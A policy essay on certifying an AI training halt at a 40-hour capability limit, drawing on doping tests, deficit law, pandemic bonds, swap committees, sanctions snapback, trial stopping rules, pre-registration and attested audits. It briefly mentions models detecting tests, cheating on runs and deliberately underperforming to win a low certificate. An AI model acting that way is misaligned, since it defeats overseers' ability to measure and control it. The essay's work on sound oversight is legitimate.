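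The case of the Kenyan runner Bernard Lagat shows why a single reading isn't enough. His A sample tested positive for EPO in August 2003, and he missed the world championships in Paris. The B sample didn't confirm the result, and the athletics federation cleared him, but too late for him to compete. Under the rule, there is no violation based on a sample if the second analysis doesn't support the first, and nobody has to work out why the readings differed.

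Second opinions haven't fully solved the problem. In 2023 the Australian runner Peter Bol had a positive A sample for EPO and an atypical B sample. Australia's anti-doping agency lifted his suspension and later dropped the case. An outside expert can catch a careless reading, but probably not a mistake that the whole field makes. Scientists have since found a gene variant, mostly in people of East Asian descent, that can make natural EPO look synthetic in the usual test, and two experts who didn't know about it could easily both misread the result.

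### The swimmers nobody charged

In the first days of 2021, 23 leading Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, at a national competition. The concentrations were very low, below 2 nanograms per millilitre. Chinese investigators later reported traces of the drug in the kitchen of the hotel where the swimmers had stayed.

China's anti-doping agency concluded the food had been contaminated and the swimmers weren't at fault. It didn't suspend or charge any of them, or publish the results. WADA decided it couldn't disprove the explanation and did not appeal. Several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned about the tests only in April 2024, from the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD.

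Contamination is a good reason not to ban an athlete, but under strict liability it doesn't undo the violation, because the drug was in the samples. On an ordinary reading of the Code, the swimmers should have been provisionally suspended, at least until they showed that contamination was likely, and should have lost their results from the competition even if they were not banned. Instead, the agency used the contamination explanation to avoid bringing a case.

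WADA asked Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to review its handling of the case. He reported in 2024 that he found no sign of favouritism towards China and that the decision not to appeal was reasonable, but he criticised the procedure the Chinese agency had followed. Travis Tygart, who runs the US Anti-Doping Agency, objected that WADA had chosen the reviewer and set him narrow questions. Critics also pointed out that nobody had explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen.

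Cottier may be right that WADA had good reason to expect to lose an appeal, but the critics are also right that an independent panel should have heard the evidence. The Russian skater Kamila Valieva tested positive for a similar trace of the same drug later in 2021. She also offered an innocent explanation, involving her grandfather's medicine, but CAS heard her case, didn't believe the explanation, and banned her for four years.

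The 2027 Code closes part of this gap. An organisation that wants to drop a positive finding outside the normal process will have to notify the athlete and ask an independent expert for a written opinion. It must then give its decision and the opinion to everyone entitled to appeal. The Code's example is a group of athletes who probably took in a drug from a contaminated source. The organisation can reject the expert's advice, but it has to pay the other side's costs and may face sanctions if an appeal then establishes a violation.

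This still leaves the decision with the organisation, which may be the athletes' own national agency, but the organisation can no longer decide in secret.

### Which safeguards would suit AI tests

That last rule is probably the easiest to copy. A certifier under the 40-hour clause who receives a result of 90 hours might decide that the tasks had leaked and reject it. The certifier could be right, but the effect would be the same as declining to charge the swimmers. The agreement could require an outside opinion and notice to the other parties before anyone sets aside a result over the limit.

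The burden-shifting rule for laboratories would also work for AI tests. If a developer showed that the testers had probably broken the agreed procedure in a way that could have raised the score, the testers would have to prove that the breach hadn't raised it. As with Veerpalu's blood, the direction of the error matters. A scoring bug that rejected correct answers can't explain a result that was too high, so it shouldn't help a developer avoid a halt.

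Testers would first have to earn the presumption that they followed the procedure. A certifier could send them an older model under a false name, as WADA does with its known samples, and compare their result with the established one. The disguise may be hard to maintain, since models often reveal who made them. Testing an old model also wouldn't expose every problem with testing a new one, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

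Second opinions are useful for any result that depends on reading a transcript, such as whether a model cheated on a run. If two reviewers classified the runs separately, without knowing how each choice would affect the total, their disagreements could at least show how many classifications were doubtful. The decision rule would still have to specify how to count the cheated runs. After the Veerpalu case, the arbitrators advised recording every excluded sample with a reason, and the same advice applies to excluded runs.

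The B sample is harder to reproduce in AI testing. AI testers have one advantage, because they can copy a model's weights exactly, whereas a urine sample can be used up. But running the same tasks again repeats the errors built into the first run. Using a different set of tasks avoids some of those errors, but the two results may then differ even if neither team makes a mistake.

Suppose the first set gives 45 hours and the second 37. Under the rule for A and B samples, both results have to exceed the 40-hour limit, so the model doesn't count as having reached it. But if the two sets are equally good, the best estimate is their geometric mean, about 41 hours, which is over the limit.

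Requiring two positives also makes it easier to miss a dangerous model. If a single test gives a false alarm 10% of the time and catches a model over the limit 80% of the time, requiring two independent positives cuts false alarms to 1% but catches only 64% of models over the limit. Sports authorities accept this because a false accusation can ruin an athlete's career, while a missed doper mostly harms other competitors. Drafters who think a missed halt is worse than a false one should not copy the two-positive requirement or WADA's practice of applying changed limits only when they help the athlete.

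Doping laboratories also have a much easier object to measure. They know the structure of most of the molecules they look for and can buy pure samples for comparison, while AI testers have no such reference sample for a 40-hour time horizon. Trimetazidine is also the same substance in every swimmer, whether or not it is being tested for, whereas a model can detect a test and behave differently. The growth-hormone and EPO tests are closer to AI testing than the salbutamol test is, because laboratories have to distinguish the drug from something the body makes, and these tests have produced much of the trouble.

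Anti-doping organisations can store samples and retest them for up to ten years, which helps them catch drugs that were undetectable at first. Retests from the 2012 London Olympics led to dozens of new cases. Developers could preserve each certified model so that testers can re-examine it with better tools. This would expose bad certificates, but it's a weaker remedy for AI. A sports federation can still take back a medal after ten years, but by then a developer may have used the model to build several successors.

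Sport's rule on refusing tests might be the most valuable one to borrow. An athlete in the main testing pool commits a violation if she misses three tests in 12 months, even if nobody finds a drug, and each failure to file her whereabouts counts towards the three. A halt agreement could likewise treat a developer that withholds a model, or the logs testers need, as having reached the limit. Anthropic would then have faced a penalty for dropping METR's planned check of its computing power midway through.

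## Other automatic rules and the people who certify them

Outside sport, legislators, bankers and diplomats have also written rules meant to take effect without a new decision. The US Congress did so in 1985, when it kept failing to agree on how to reduce the federal deficit.

### The deficit law

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, the Act required across-the-board cuts, half from defence and half from other non-exempt programmes.

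The President's and Congress's budget offices each estimated the deficit and calculated the cuts, programme by programme. They sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, who heads the federal audit office. He reviewed it and sent his own figures to the President. With a few exceptions, the President had to order exactly the cuts the Comptroller General specified. Congress could avoid them only by passing its own savings in time.

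A congressman sued within hours of the President signing the Act. Its defenders argued that the Comptroller General's task was essentially mechanical, but the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Chief Justice Burger wrote in the opinion, reproduced by Justia, that the Comptroller General had to "exercise judgment concerning facts" that affected how the Act applied, and had to interpret the Act to determine which calculations it required. That amounted to executing the law, which the Constitution doesn't allow an officer to do if Congress can remove him by means other than impeachment.

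Congress had never removed a Comptroller General, and Justice White argued in dissent that it was unlikely to. Congress could remove one only for listed causes, such as inefficiency or neglect of duty, but the majority thought those causes were broad enough to cover almost anything Congress disliked. The majority also agreed with the lower court that an officer who wants to keep his job will try to please whoever can dismiss him, even without a threat.

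If a court struck down this procedure, the Act sent the two budget offices' report to a joint committee of Congress instead. The cuts would then take effect only if both houses passed them and the President signed, as with any ordinary bill. In 1987 Congress made the cuts automatic again by giving the final calculation to the President's budget office. This was constitutional, but according to the lower court, the House had wanted the Comptroller General involved to protect against that office's bias.

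The trigger also depended on a forecast. The deficit target for fiscal year 1990 was $100 billion, but the actual deficit was $221 billion. Part of the gap was the cost of rescuing failed savings banks, but the law had no way to make further cuts once the forecast proved wrong. An AI halt that lets a certifier rely on expected capabilities, as Anthropic's policy does, would need a way to correct a bad forecast.

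The rule had some force. The first cuts, $11.7 billion for 1986, went ahead, and the President had little power to spare the programmes he liked, apart from some one-time flexibility within the defence half of the cuts. But Congress was much less constrained because it could amend the Act. When the law would have required far larger cuts in 1990, Congress replaced the deficit targets with a different system.

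### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to help poor countries fight epidemics. The World Bank (2017) listed $225 million of Class A notes and $95 million of riskier Class B notes. Investors earned interest, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the contract's conditions. The bank arranged further cover through swaps. AIR Worldwide, which models catastrophes for insurers, would do the calculation, and its answer would bind the bank and the investors.

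The conditions were so demanding that the bonds didn't pay for an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* explains that the outbreak passed the threshold for deaths but didn't meet the condition on spread across borders. This required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had only a few.

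Covid-19 easily passed the thresholds for cases and deaths. The contract also required that 12 weeks had gone by since the outbreak began, so someone had to decide the start date. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond* reports that the World Bank confirmed a start date of 31 December 2019, which meant the 12 weeks ended on 23 March. Counting from 30 January, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, would have moved the end to late April.

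The last condition was that total cases in the eligible countries were growing exponentially over a rolling period. China was one of those countries, and its case numbers had levelled off after mid-February, which could make rapid growth elsewhere harder to see in the total. As a simplified example, suppose one country has 80,000 cases and no new ones, while the others have 1,000 between them and that number doubles every week. After four weeks the others have 16,000 cases, but the combined total has grown by less than a fifth, from 81,000 to 96,000.

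AIR reported on 9 April that growth was not exponential, so no payment was due. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank’s pandemic* noted that the disease had by then killed more than 100,000 people worldwide. DBRS Morningstar's *Growth Rate of Eligible Coronavirus Cases Is the Last Hurdle* forecast that the growth condition would be met by late May, once most of the effect of China's plateau had dropped out of the 12-week window, but a later calculation triggered the bonds and swaps in mid-April. They paid $195.8 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* reports that $63.3 million was paid in April. The remaining $132.5 million came from the bonds about a month later, and Class B investors lost their entire investment.

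AIR seems to have had very little discretion. The contract's drafters had made most of the judgments three years earlier, when they chose the countries, the window and the formula without knowing how an outbreak in China would affect them. The process was slow for emergency aid, and GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* blamed the complex criteria. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

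However, the rule worked very well as a constraint. It stopped the bank from getting the money early by citing the death toll, and a week or so later it stopped the investors from keeping the money by citing the first report.

### Greece and the swap dealers

A credit default swap is a contract that works much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults or forces losses on its lenders. Thousands of contracts may depend on the same borrower, so the parties agree in advance to accept one ruling on whether a "credit event" has occurred. A committee of 15 voting firms makes that ruling, and its members are ten dealers, mostly large banks, and five investors, such as hedge funds. The committee's secretary in 2012 was the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body without a vote.

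ISDA's *Greek Sovereign CDS Credit Event Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2012) explains that the dealers qualified mainly by how many of these swaps they had traded in the past year. The firms that traded the most therefore held two-thirds of the votes. A dealer would lose money from a "yes" if it had sold more protection on Greece than it had bought, and gain if it had bought more. Members might also own Greek bonds. European officials had reason to want a "no" because they feared a payout would spread panic to other indebted countries.

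The definition's two important requirements for Greece were that lenders suffer one of several listed harms, such as a reduction in what the borrower owed them, and that the change bind all holders of the debt. In February 2012 the Greek parliament passed a law letting a majority of bondholders impose a loss on the rest. A market participant asked the committee whether this was already a credit event, and on 1 March the committee answered unanimously that it was not. ISDA's reason was that Greece had not yet used its new power, and the committees don't rule on events that may happen later.

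Greece used the power on 9 March, and the committee ruled the same day. ISDA's *Restructuring Credit Event Has Occurred with Respect to The Hellenic Republic* (2012) records another unanimous vote, this time that a credit event had occurred. Ten days later, an auction valued the bonds at 21.5% of their face value, so sellers had to pay the other 78.5%, or roughly $2.5 billion on a net exposure of about $3.2 billion.

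The first ruling looks correct on the text, because a law that allows a forced loss hasn't yet forced one on anybody, though many investors took the ruling as a sign that the banks were protecting themselves. The second ruling is better evidence that the definition constrained the members, because all 15 voted for a payout that some of them may have had to fund and that European governments had tried to avoid. Still, if enough bondholders had accepted the exchange that Greece didn't need its power to force losses, they would have taken a similar loss without triggering the swaps.

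The procedure probably helped too. A ruling needed 12 votes, so the ten dealers couldn't make one without at least two investors. A split committee had to send the question to outside reviewers. ISDA also published every firm's vote, which made it embarrassing to vote for an obviously wrong answer.

### The sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them without giving Russia or China a veto. Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution, which appear in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), made this possible. A state that was party to the deal could notify the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution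 keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the sanctions would return at midnight Greenwich time. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions, and no other member could prevent it.

The trigger was a notice based on a belief that a violation had occurred, and nobody had to prove it to an inspector or a court. France, Germany and the UK, known as the E3, gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing a uranium stockpile more than 40 times the agreed limit.

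Iran, Russia and China mainly disputed the E3's right to send it. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they said the E3 had kept some national sanctions in breach of the deal, had sided with the United States after it withdrew, and had not first exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. The E3 replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) that they had started that procedure in January 2020.

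The E3 have the stronger textual argument. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" the parties to use the dispute procedure, and paragraph 11 doesn't make it a condition of giving notice. A more serious objection is that a state which breaks a deal can't rely on it, but the resolution doesn't specify who should decide that objection.

Two resolutions to extend the relief each got four of the nine votes they needed, and the 30 days ran out on the night of 27 September. The UN Secretariat then notified member states that the sanctions were back and restored the list of people and companies they covered.

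The same clause had produced the opposite result in August 2020, when the United States gave notice two years after leaving the deal. It argued that it still counted as an original participant, but 13 of the Council's 15 members called the notice void. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief says no action on UN Iran sanctions due to 'uncertainty'*, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he could not proceed because it was uncertain whether the process had begun. He did nothing to restore the sanctions, and most governments ignored them.

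Both times, somebody had to judge whether the notice was valid before the automatic process could begin, although the resolution gave nobody that task. UN officials did it, largely following the majority of the Council.

The rule took away the veto that Russia and China could normally have used to protect Iran, but it could not make them help enforce the sanctions. A year later, The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) described a committee with no chair and no panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions remain in effect. The drafters made the sanctions return automatically but left the appointment of their monitors to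 a vote. An AI halt could fail in the same way if training had to stop automatically but the parties still had to agree on who would inspect the data centres.

### Stopping a clinical trial

Medical researchers have used numerical stopping rules for decades, and mostly decided against making them automatic.

In a large clinical trial, a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians looks at the results several times before the end. Each extra look raises the chance of a false result, as does each rerun of an AI test. If a treatment does nothing and researchers accept any result with a p-value below 5%, they will get a false success 5% of the time with one look and about 14% of the time with five evenly spaced looks.

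Stopping boundaries solve this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same strict cutoff every time in 1977. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts extremely strict and relaxes. For five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, the p-value has to be below these figures:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
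| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

A p-value of 0.01 at the second look would therefore cross Pocock's boundary but fall well short of the other boundary. Researchers choose the boundary before the trial begins.

Committees treat the boundary as guidance because it usually covers one outcome, while they must also consider side effects, other trials and data quality. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, a heart failure drug, an early difference in deaths crossed the boundary, but the committee, which included Pocock, let the trials continue. By the end the difference had shrunk, with a p-value of 0.055, so an automatic stop would have led doctors to overestimate the benefit. In 2004 the US National Institutes of Health ended a Women's Health Initiative trial of oestrogen because of strokes, although the results had crossed no boundary and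 the monitoring committee was divided.

The committee only recommends, and the sponsor decides. A company that pays for a trial also pays the committee's members, and usually hopes for an early success. The boundary is called guidance, but it is much stricter than that for claims of early success. Claiming success before the results cross it can add false successes, and regulators are unlikely to accept such a claim. Continuing after the results cross it doesn't add false successes, so the committee's discretion is mostly to continue the trial, which doesn't serve the sponsor's hope for an early success.

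That asymmetry would suit an AI halt. A certifier could have the power to stop a model measured at 34 hours if other evidence is alarming, but not to let one measured at 90 hours continue.

### Computer contracts and a jacket

Some programmers have tried to remove the certifier with smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain and pay it out when a condition is met. Nobody can then stop the payment. But a blockchain is a shared record that many computers have to reproduce exactly, so the program can read only what is already on it. Someone has to supply outside facts, such as an election result or an AI model's test score, through a service called an oracle, and the program will act on a false report the same way it acts on a true one.

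Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, uses an oracle called UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and if others keep disputing it, people who own UMA's tokens vote. In 2025 a market that drew more than $200 million in bets asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in June in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news organisations called it a suit, but the token holders ruled that he had not worn one.

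"Suit" has open texture, much like Hart's "vehicle", and the outfit was a borderline case. The more worrying problem was that token holders could bet on the question they were voting on. The code settled the bets as intended, but all the discretion had moved to anonymous voters who didn't have to disclose any stake in the outcome. A smart contract that cut off a developer's computing power at 40 hours would need the same kind of report, and would be no more reliable than whoever sent it.

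### How the certifiers compare

| Rule | Certifier | Conflict of interest | Appeal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit law, as first passed | Comptroller General | Congress could remove him | None against his figures, but Congress could pass its own savings | About two months each year |
| Pandemic bonds | AIR Worldwide | The issuer appointed it, and insurers are its customers | None | 17 days from the end of the 12 weeks to the first report |
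| Credit default swaps | Committee of 15 firms | Members trade the contracts | Outside reviewers, if fewer than 12 agree | Same day for Greece |
| Sanctions on Iran | Any state in the deal, with UN officials judging the notice in practice | The notifying state is a party to the dispute | None specified | 30 days |
| Clinical trials | Monitoring committee advises, sponsor decides | The sponsor pays the committee | None, though regulators review the evidence later | Usually days after each planned look |
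| Polymarket's suit question | UMA token holders | Voters could bet on the result | None after the final vote | About two weeks |

Conflicts of interest are a poor guide to how well these rules worked. The swap committee had some of the most obvious conflicts but still made two defensible rulings in nine days. Its members had a narrow definition to apply to a public fact, and their names appeared next to their votes. The token holders had similar conflicts, but their question was vaguer and their names weren't attached to their votes. AIR had much less at stake than the dealers, but the money still arrived late under its calculation because of choices other people had made in 2017.

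The lack of an appeal did less harm than one might expect, at least where the text was precise. Nobody could appeal against AIR's first report, but an appeal would probably have failed because the growth condition hadn't been met. The 2020 dispute over Iran was worse because the parties disagreed about who could give notice and had no agreed judge, so each side acted on its own reading.

Whether anyone could resist a ruling after certification mattered at least as much. Bond investors had already handed over their money, and swap sellers had usually posted collateral, so neither could do much about a ruling they disliked. Congress, however, could repeal its own targets, and Russia and China could keep the sanctions short of staff. A developer facing a halt would be closer to Congress than to the bondholders, since it would still have the chips, the model and the engineers after certification.

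## Constraining the testers: pre-registration and separation of duties

The committee that ruled on Greece's debt had the advantages of a definition written before Greece got into trouble and a process in which no firm could decide alone. AI testers can work under the same constraints. Pre-registration means publishing the test plan and the decision rule before anyone knows a result. Separation of duties means giving the steps of a test to different people, so that nobody controls the outcome alone.

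Pre-registration is meant to stop testers from choosing their methods to get a particular result. Suppose the tester of the 34-hour model has five choices to make, such as which scaffold to use and how to treat cheated runs, and each one multiplies or divides the result by 1.1. The 32 possible combinations give horizons from 21 to 55 hours, and six of them exceed 40. A tester who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick which result to certify, and she could probably defend each choice.

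### Twenty-nine answers from one dataset

Honest experts do make different choices. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The organisers compared the answers as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median answer was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest.

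The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of their methods explained the differences in their answers.

The full range exaggerates the disagreement. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lay between 1.0 and 1.5, and the team with the highest estimate gave an interval from 0.11 to almost 79. Most of the teams' results would have given much the same rough idea of the effect's size. But small differences matter more for a trigger. If a rule had applied to any odds ratio above 1.35, 12 teams would have triggered it and 17 would not.

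Some of the disagreement came from one questionable choice. Ten teams had controlled for a player's club or league, but the data recorded only where he was playing when the organisers obtained it, often not where he had received his cards. After an analyst noticed that this might explain some of the null results, the organisers asked those teams to rerun their models without the two variables and let them decide which version to keep. That was reasonable for a research project, but in a test for an AI halt it would have let the testers choose a result after seeing both.

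The same problem occurs outside football. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in April 2026, covers 100 studies, each reanalysed by at least five independent analysts. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance.

Pre-registration can't show which analysis is best. It makes people choose one while they still don't know whom the choice will help.

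### Evidence from heart trials and economics

The best-known evidence that pre-registration changes results comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered the main outcome in advance for all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones.

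The earlier researchers may have measured many outcomes and reported whichever showed a benefit. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one, so researchers might have reported almost half of these trials as successes if they had not had to name the main outcome first.

But the comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall, because registration and the date coincide exactly, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, since the share of trials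 using placebos hardly changed, but they wrote that their design didn't allow causal conclusions. Registration probably explains part of the drop, but nobody can tell from these figures how much.

A larger study suggests that the content of the plan matters more than the act of registering. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) checked 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its result counts as statistically significant. Registered studies as a group appeared to have no less p-hacking than unregistered ones, and many registrations were too vague to constrain the researchers. However, Brodeur and colleagues found significantly less p-hacking in registered studies with a complete analysis plan.

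A developer could also easily register a vague plan. For example, "We will test the model for dangerous capabilities using the best available elicitation" could be dated and signed, but it would leave all five of the tester's choices open.

### Plans for models that don't exist yet

AI researchers have only begun to pre-register their tests. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that conferences and journals in the field don't require pre-registration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, now includes an item on whether an evaluation's developers published its design before building it.

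AI tests need registration more than most experiments because they are so cheap to repeat. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, while recruiting another group of human volunteers is slow and expensive. She measured how far an irrelevant number shifts a language model's later estimates across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. Her preregistration template requires the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the computing budget and the decision rule. It also includes the number of prompts the researchers tried beforehand, since the registered prompt may be the fifteenth version, chosen only because it gave the answer they expected.

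Registration works best when the data don't exist yet, but anyone can query a released model at any time. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, solved this by registering a test for models that hadn't been released. They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a model had to identify AI-written reviews among scientific peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by people. In the other, it compared the calories in people's food diaries on two consecutive days, where the second day's total was lower about half the time. They then tried 11 configurations, some with deliberately slanted prompts, to see which would produce a false finding.

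On 25 March 2026 they published their plan, including rules for which future models would qualify. Seven configurations had produced a false finding on the previous model. Only one of them did so on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released after the plan was published. In tests that included older models, the false findings did not carry over to the next model in about 73% of cases.

This is encouraging for a halt, because the plan would nearly always be older than the model. A developer that helped choose a scaffold because it made this year's model look weak couldn't count on the same effect next year. But seven configurations is a small sample, and sorting reviews is much simpler than writing software for 30 hours. However, if a biased setup often stops working on a new model, a good one may too, so a registered scaffold could unintentionally make the new model look less capable than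 it is.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, had a registered protocol and lists its departures from it, which is good practice. According to its methods section, the registration's timestamp is earlier than the preprint's. For a halt, the timestamp would need to be earlier than the first test run, since a tester could otherwise write the test plan after seeing the score.

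Developers can also register a forecast. Marin, an open project that trains language models, did this in spring 2026 for a model with 129 billion parameters, trained with about 10^23 operations. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch. The finished model's loss was lower than predicted. Marin's losses aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which were measured on different text.

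Beating the forecast was good news for Marin, but it would be a concern for a developer near a limit. A halt agreement could require a published forecast before every large run, and an immediate test whenever a model beats its forecast by more than a stated margin. This would make it harder for the developer to say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen reaching the limit.

### Who does what

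A good plan still depends on the people who carry it out. Under separation of duties, five people or organisations would share the work.

| Role | What they decide | What they shouldn't know or control |
|---|---|---|
| Suite keeper | The tasks, human times and scoring code | Which models are close to the limit |
| Runner | How to carry out the registered setup | The answers and the running total |
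| Grader | Whether each attempt succeeded, and whether the model cheated | Whose model it is, and what result each mark would produce |
| Certifier | Whether the result meets the decision rule | Any of the earlier steps |
| Appeal body | Whether somebody made an error that matters | The original test, in which its members took no part |

Dividing the work doesn't help by itself. Suppose each of the five has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and any one of them can change the result unnoticed. A suite keeper could do it with the human times, for example, and a grader with a few marks on long tasks. The chance that at least one is corrupt is

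1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

A single person filling all five roles would be corrupt only 5% of the time. If others check each person's work, so that it takes two corrupt people to change the result, the chance of a corrupted result falls to about 2%. The checks therefore matter more than the number of roles, and each person has to leave a record that someone else can examine.

### The auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how far such arrangements improve honesty. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to file a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure air and water pollution. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Formally, the regulator can disqualify an auditor who files false reports, but factories in the comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, much less than the measurements usually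 cost.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The changes lasted two years and had four parts.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
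- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were unreliable. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, compared with 59% in back-checks of the same group. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

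The new rules cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new set, so better auditors can't explain the change. The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

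The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the effect, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. The new rules also didn't end false reporting. In the treatment group, 39% of auditors' readings for particulate matter still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

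Most of this would transfer to AI. Developers now choose their outside evaluators, and in Anthropic's case could also redact what the evaluator wrote. A halt agreement could assign evaluators by lottery and pay them from a common fund, with each developer contributing in proportion to its computing power. The bunching is also a useful warning sign. If developers' certified results keep landing between 35 and 39 hours under a 40-hour limit, somebody should check how the testers got them, although it could take years before there are enough certificates to show a pattern.

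Paying evaluators for accuracy would be riskier. A pollution auditor and a back-checker measure the same chimney with the same equipment, so a large gap between their results usually means one did the job badly. But two AI teams can get 34 and 43 hours because one found better prompts. If evaluators lose money whenever they differ from the back-check, they will learn to use the most obvious setup and stop there. It would be safer to pay a bonus for each task that an evaluator gets the model to solve honestly and a second team can reproduce.

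### Proving which test ran

Some checks can be automated. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that makes it hard to swap the model or edit the score. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The chip's maker builds in a secret key, which the chip uses to sign a statement of what is running inside.

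In an audit, the auditor loads the encrypted test code and questions into the sealed environment, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The environment runs the test and produces one overall score. It then calculates a hash of the model, the code and the data, which is a short fingerprint for each that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs a statement that ties those fingerprints to the score and publishes it in a public log. This process hides the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor, and it lets users check later that they are talking to the model that was tested.

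This would settle several disputes that a halt could cause. A developer couldn't test one checkpoint and claim the certificate for another, as long as the certificate carried the fingerprint. A tester couldn't quietly change the scoring code, and rerunning the test inside the system would leave a log entry.

The prototype was a long way from testing a leading model. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. At that speed, one attempt that needs 10 million tokens would take about two months. The compressed model also scored 51% on a general knowledge test, against 59% for the uncompressed model, and understating a model's ability in this way would delay a halt. Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about fivefold,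 but the largest models need several processors, and in 2025 the technology didn't yet work across several at once.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker. The prototype used Amazon's hardware, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Running the same test on several makers' chips would help, though a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model or the questions.

Even a perfect system would prove only that this code, run on this model with these tasks, produced this score. The tasks might not represent the danger, the human times might be wrong, and the scaffold might be too simple for the model. A model that deliberately did badly would get an authentic certificate for its low score. The design also releases only the overall score, but testers need transcripts to find cheating. A version used for halts should keep the transcripts, encrypted and fingerprinted, for the graders.

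### A protocol for the 40-hour clause

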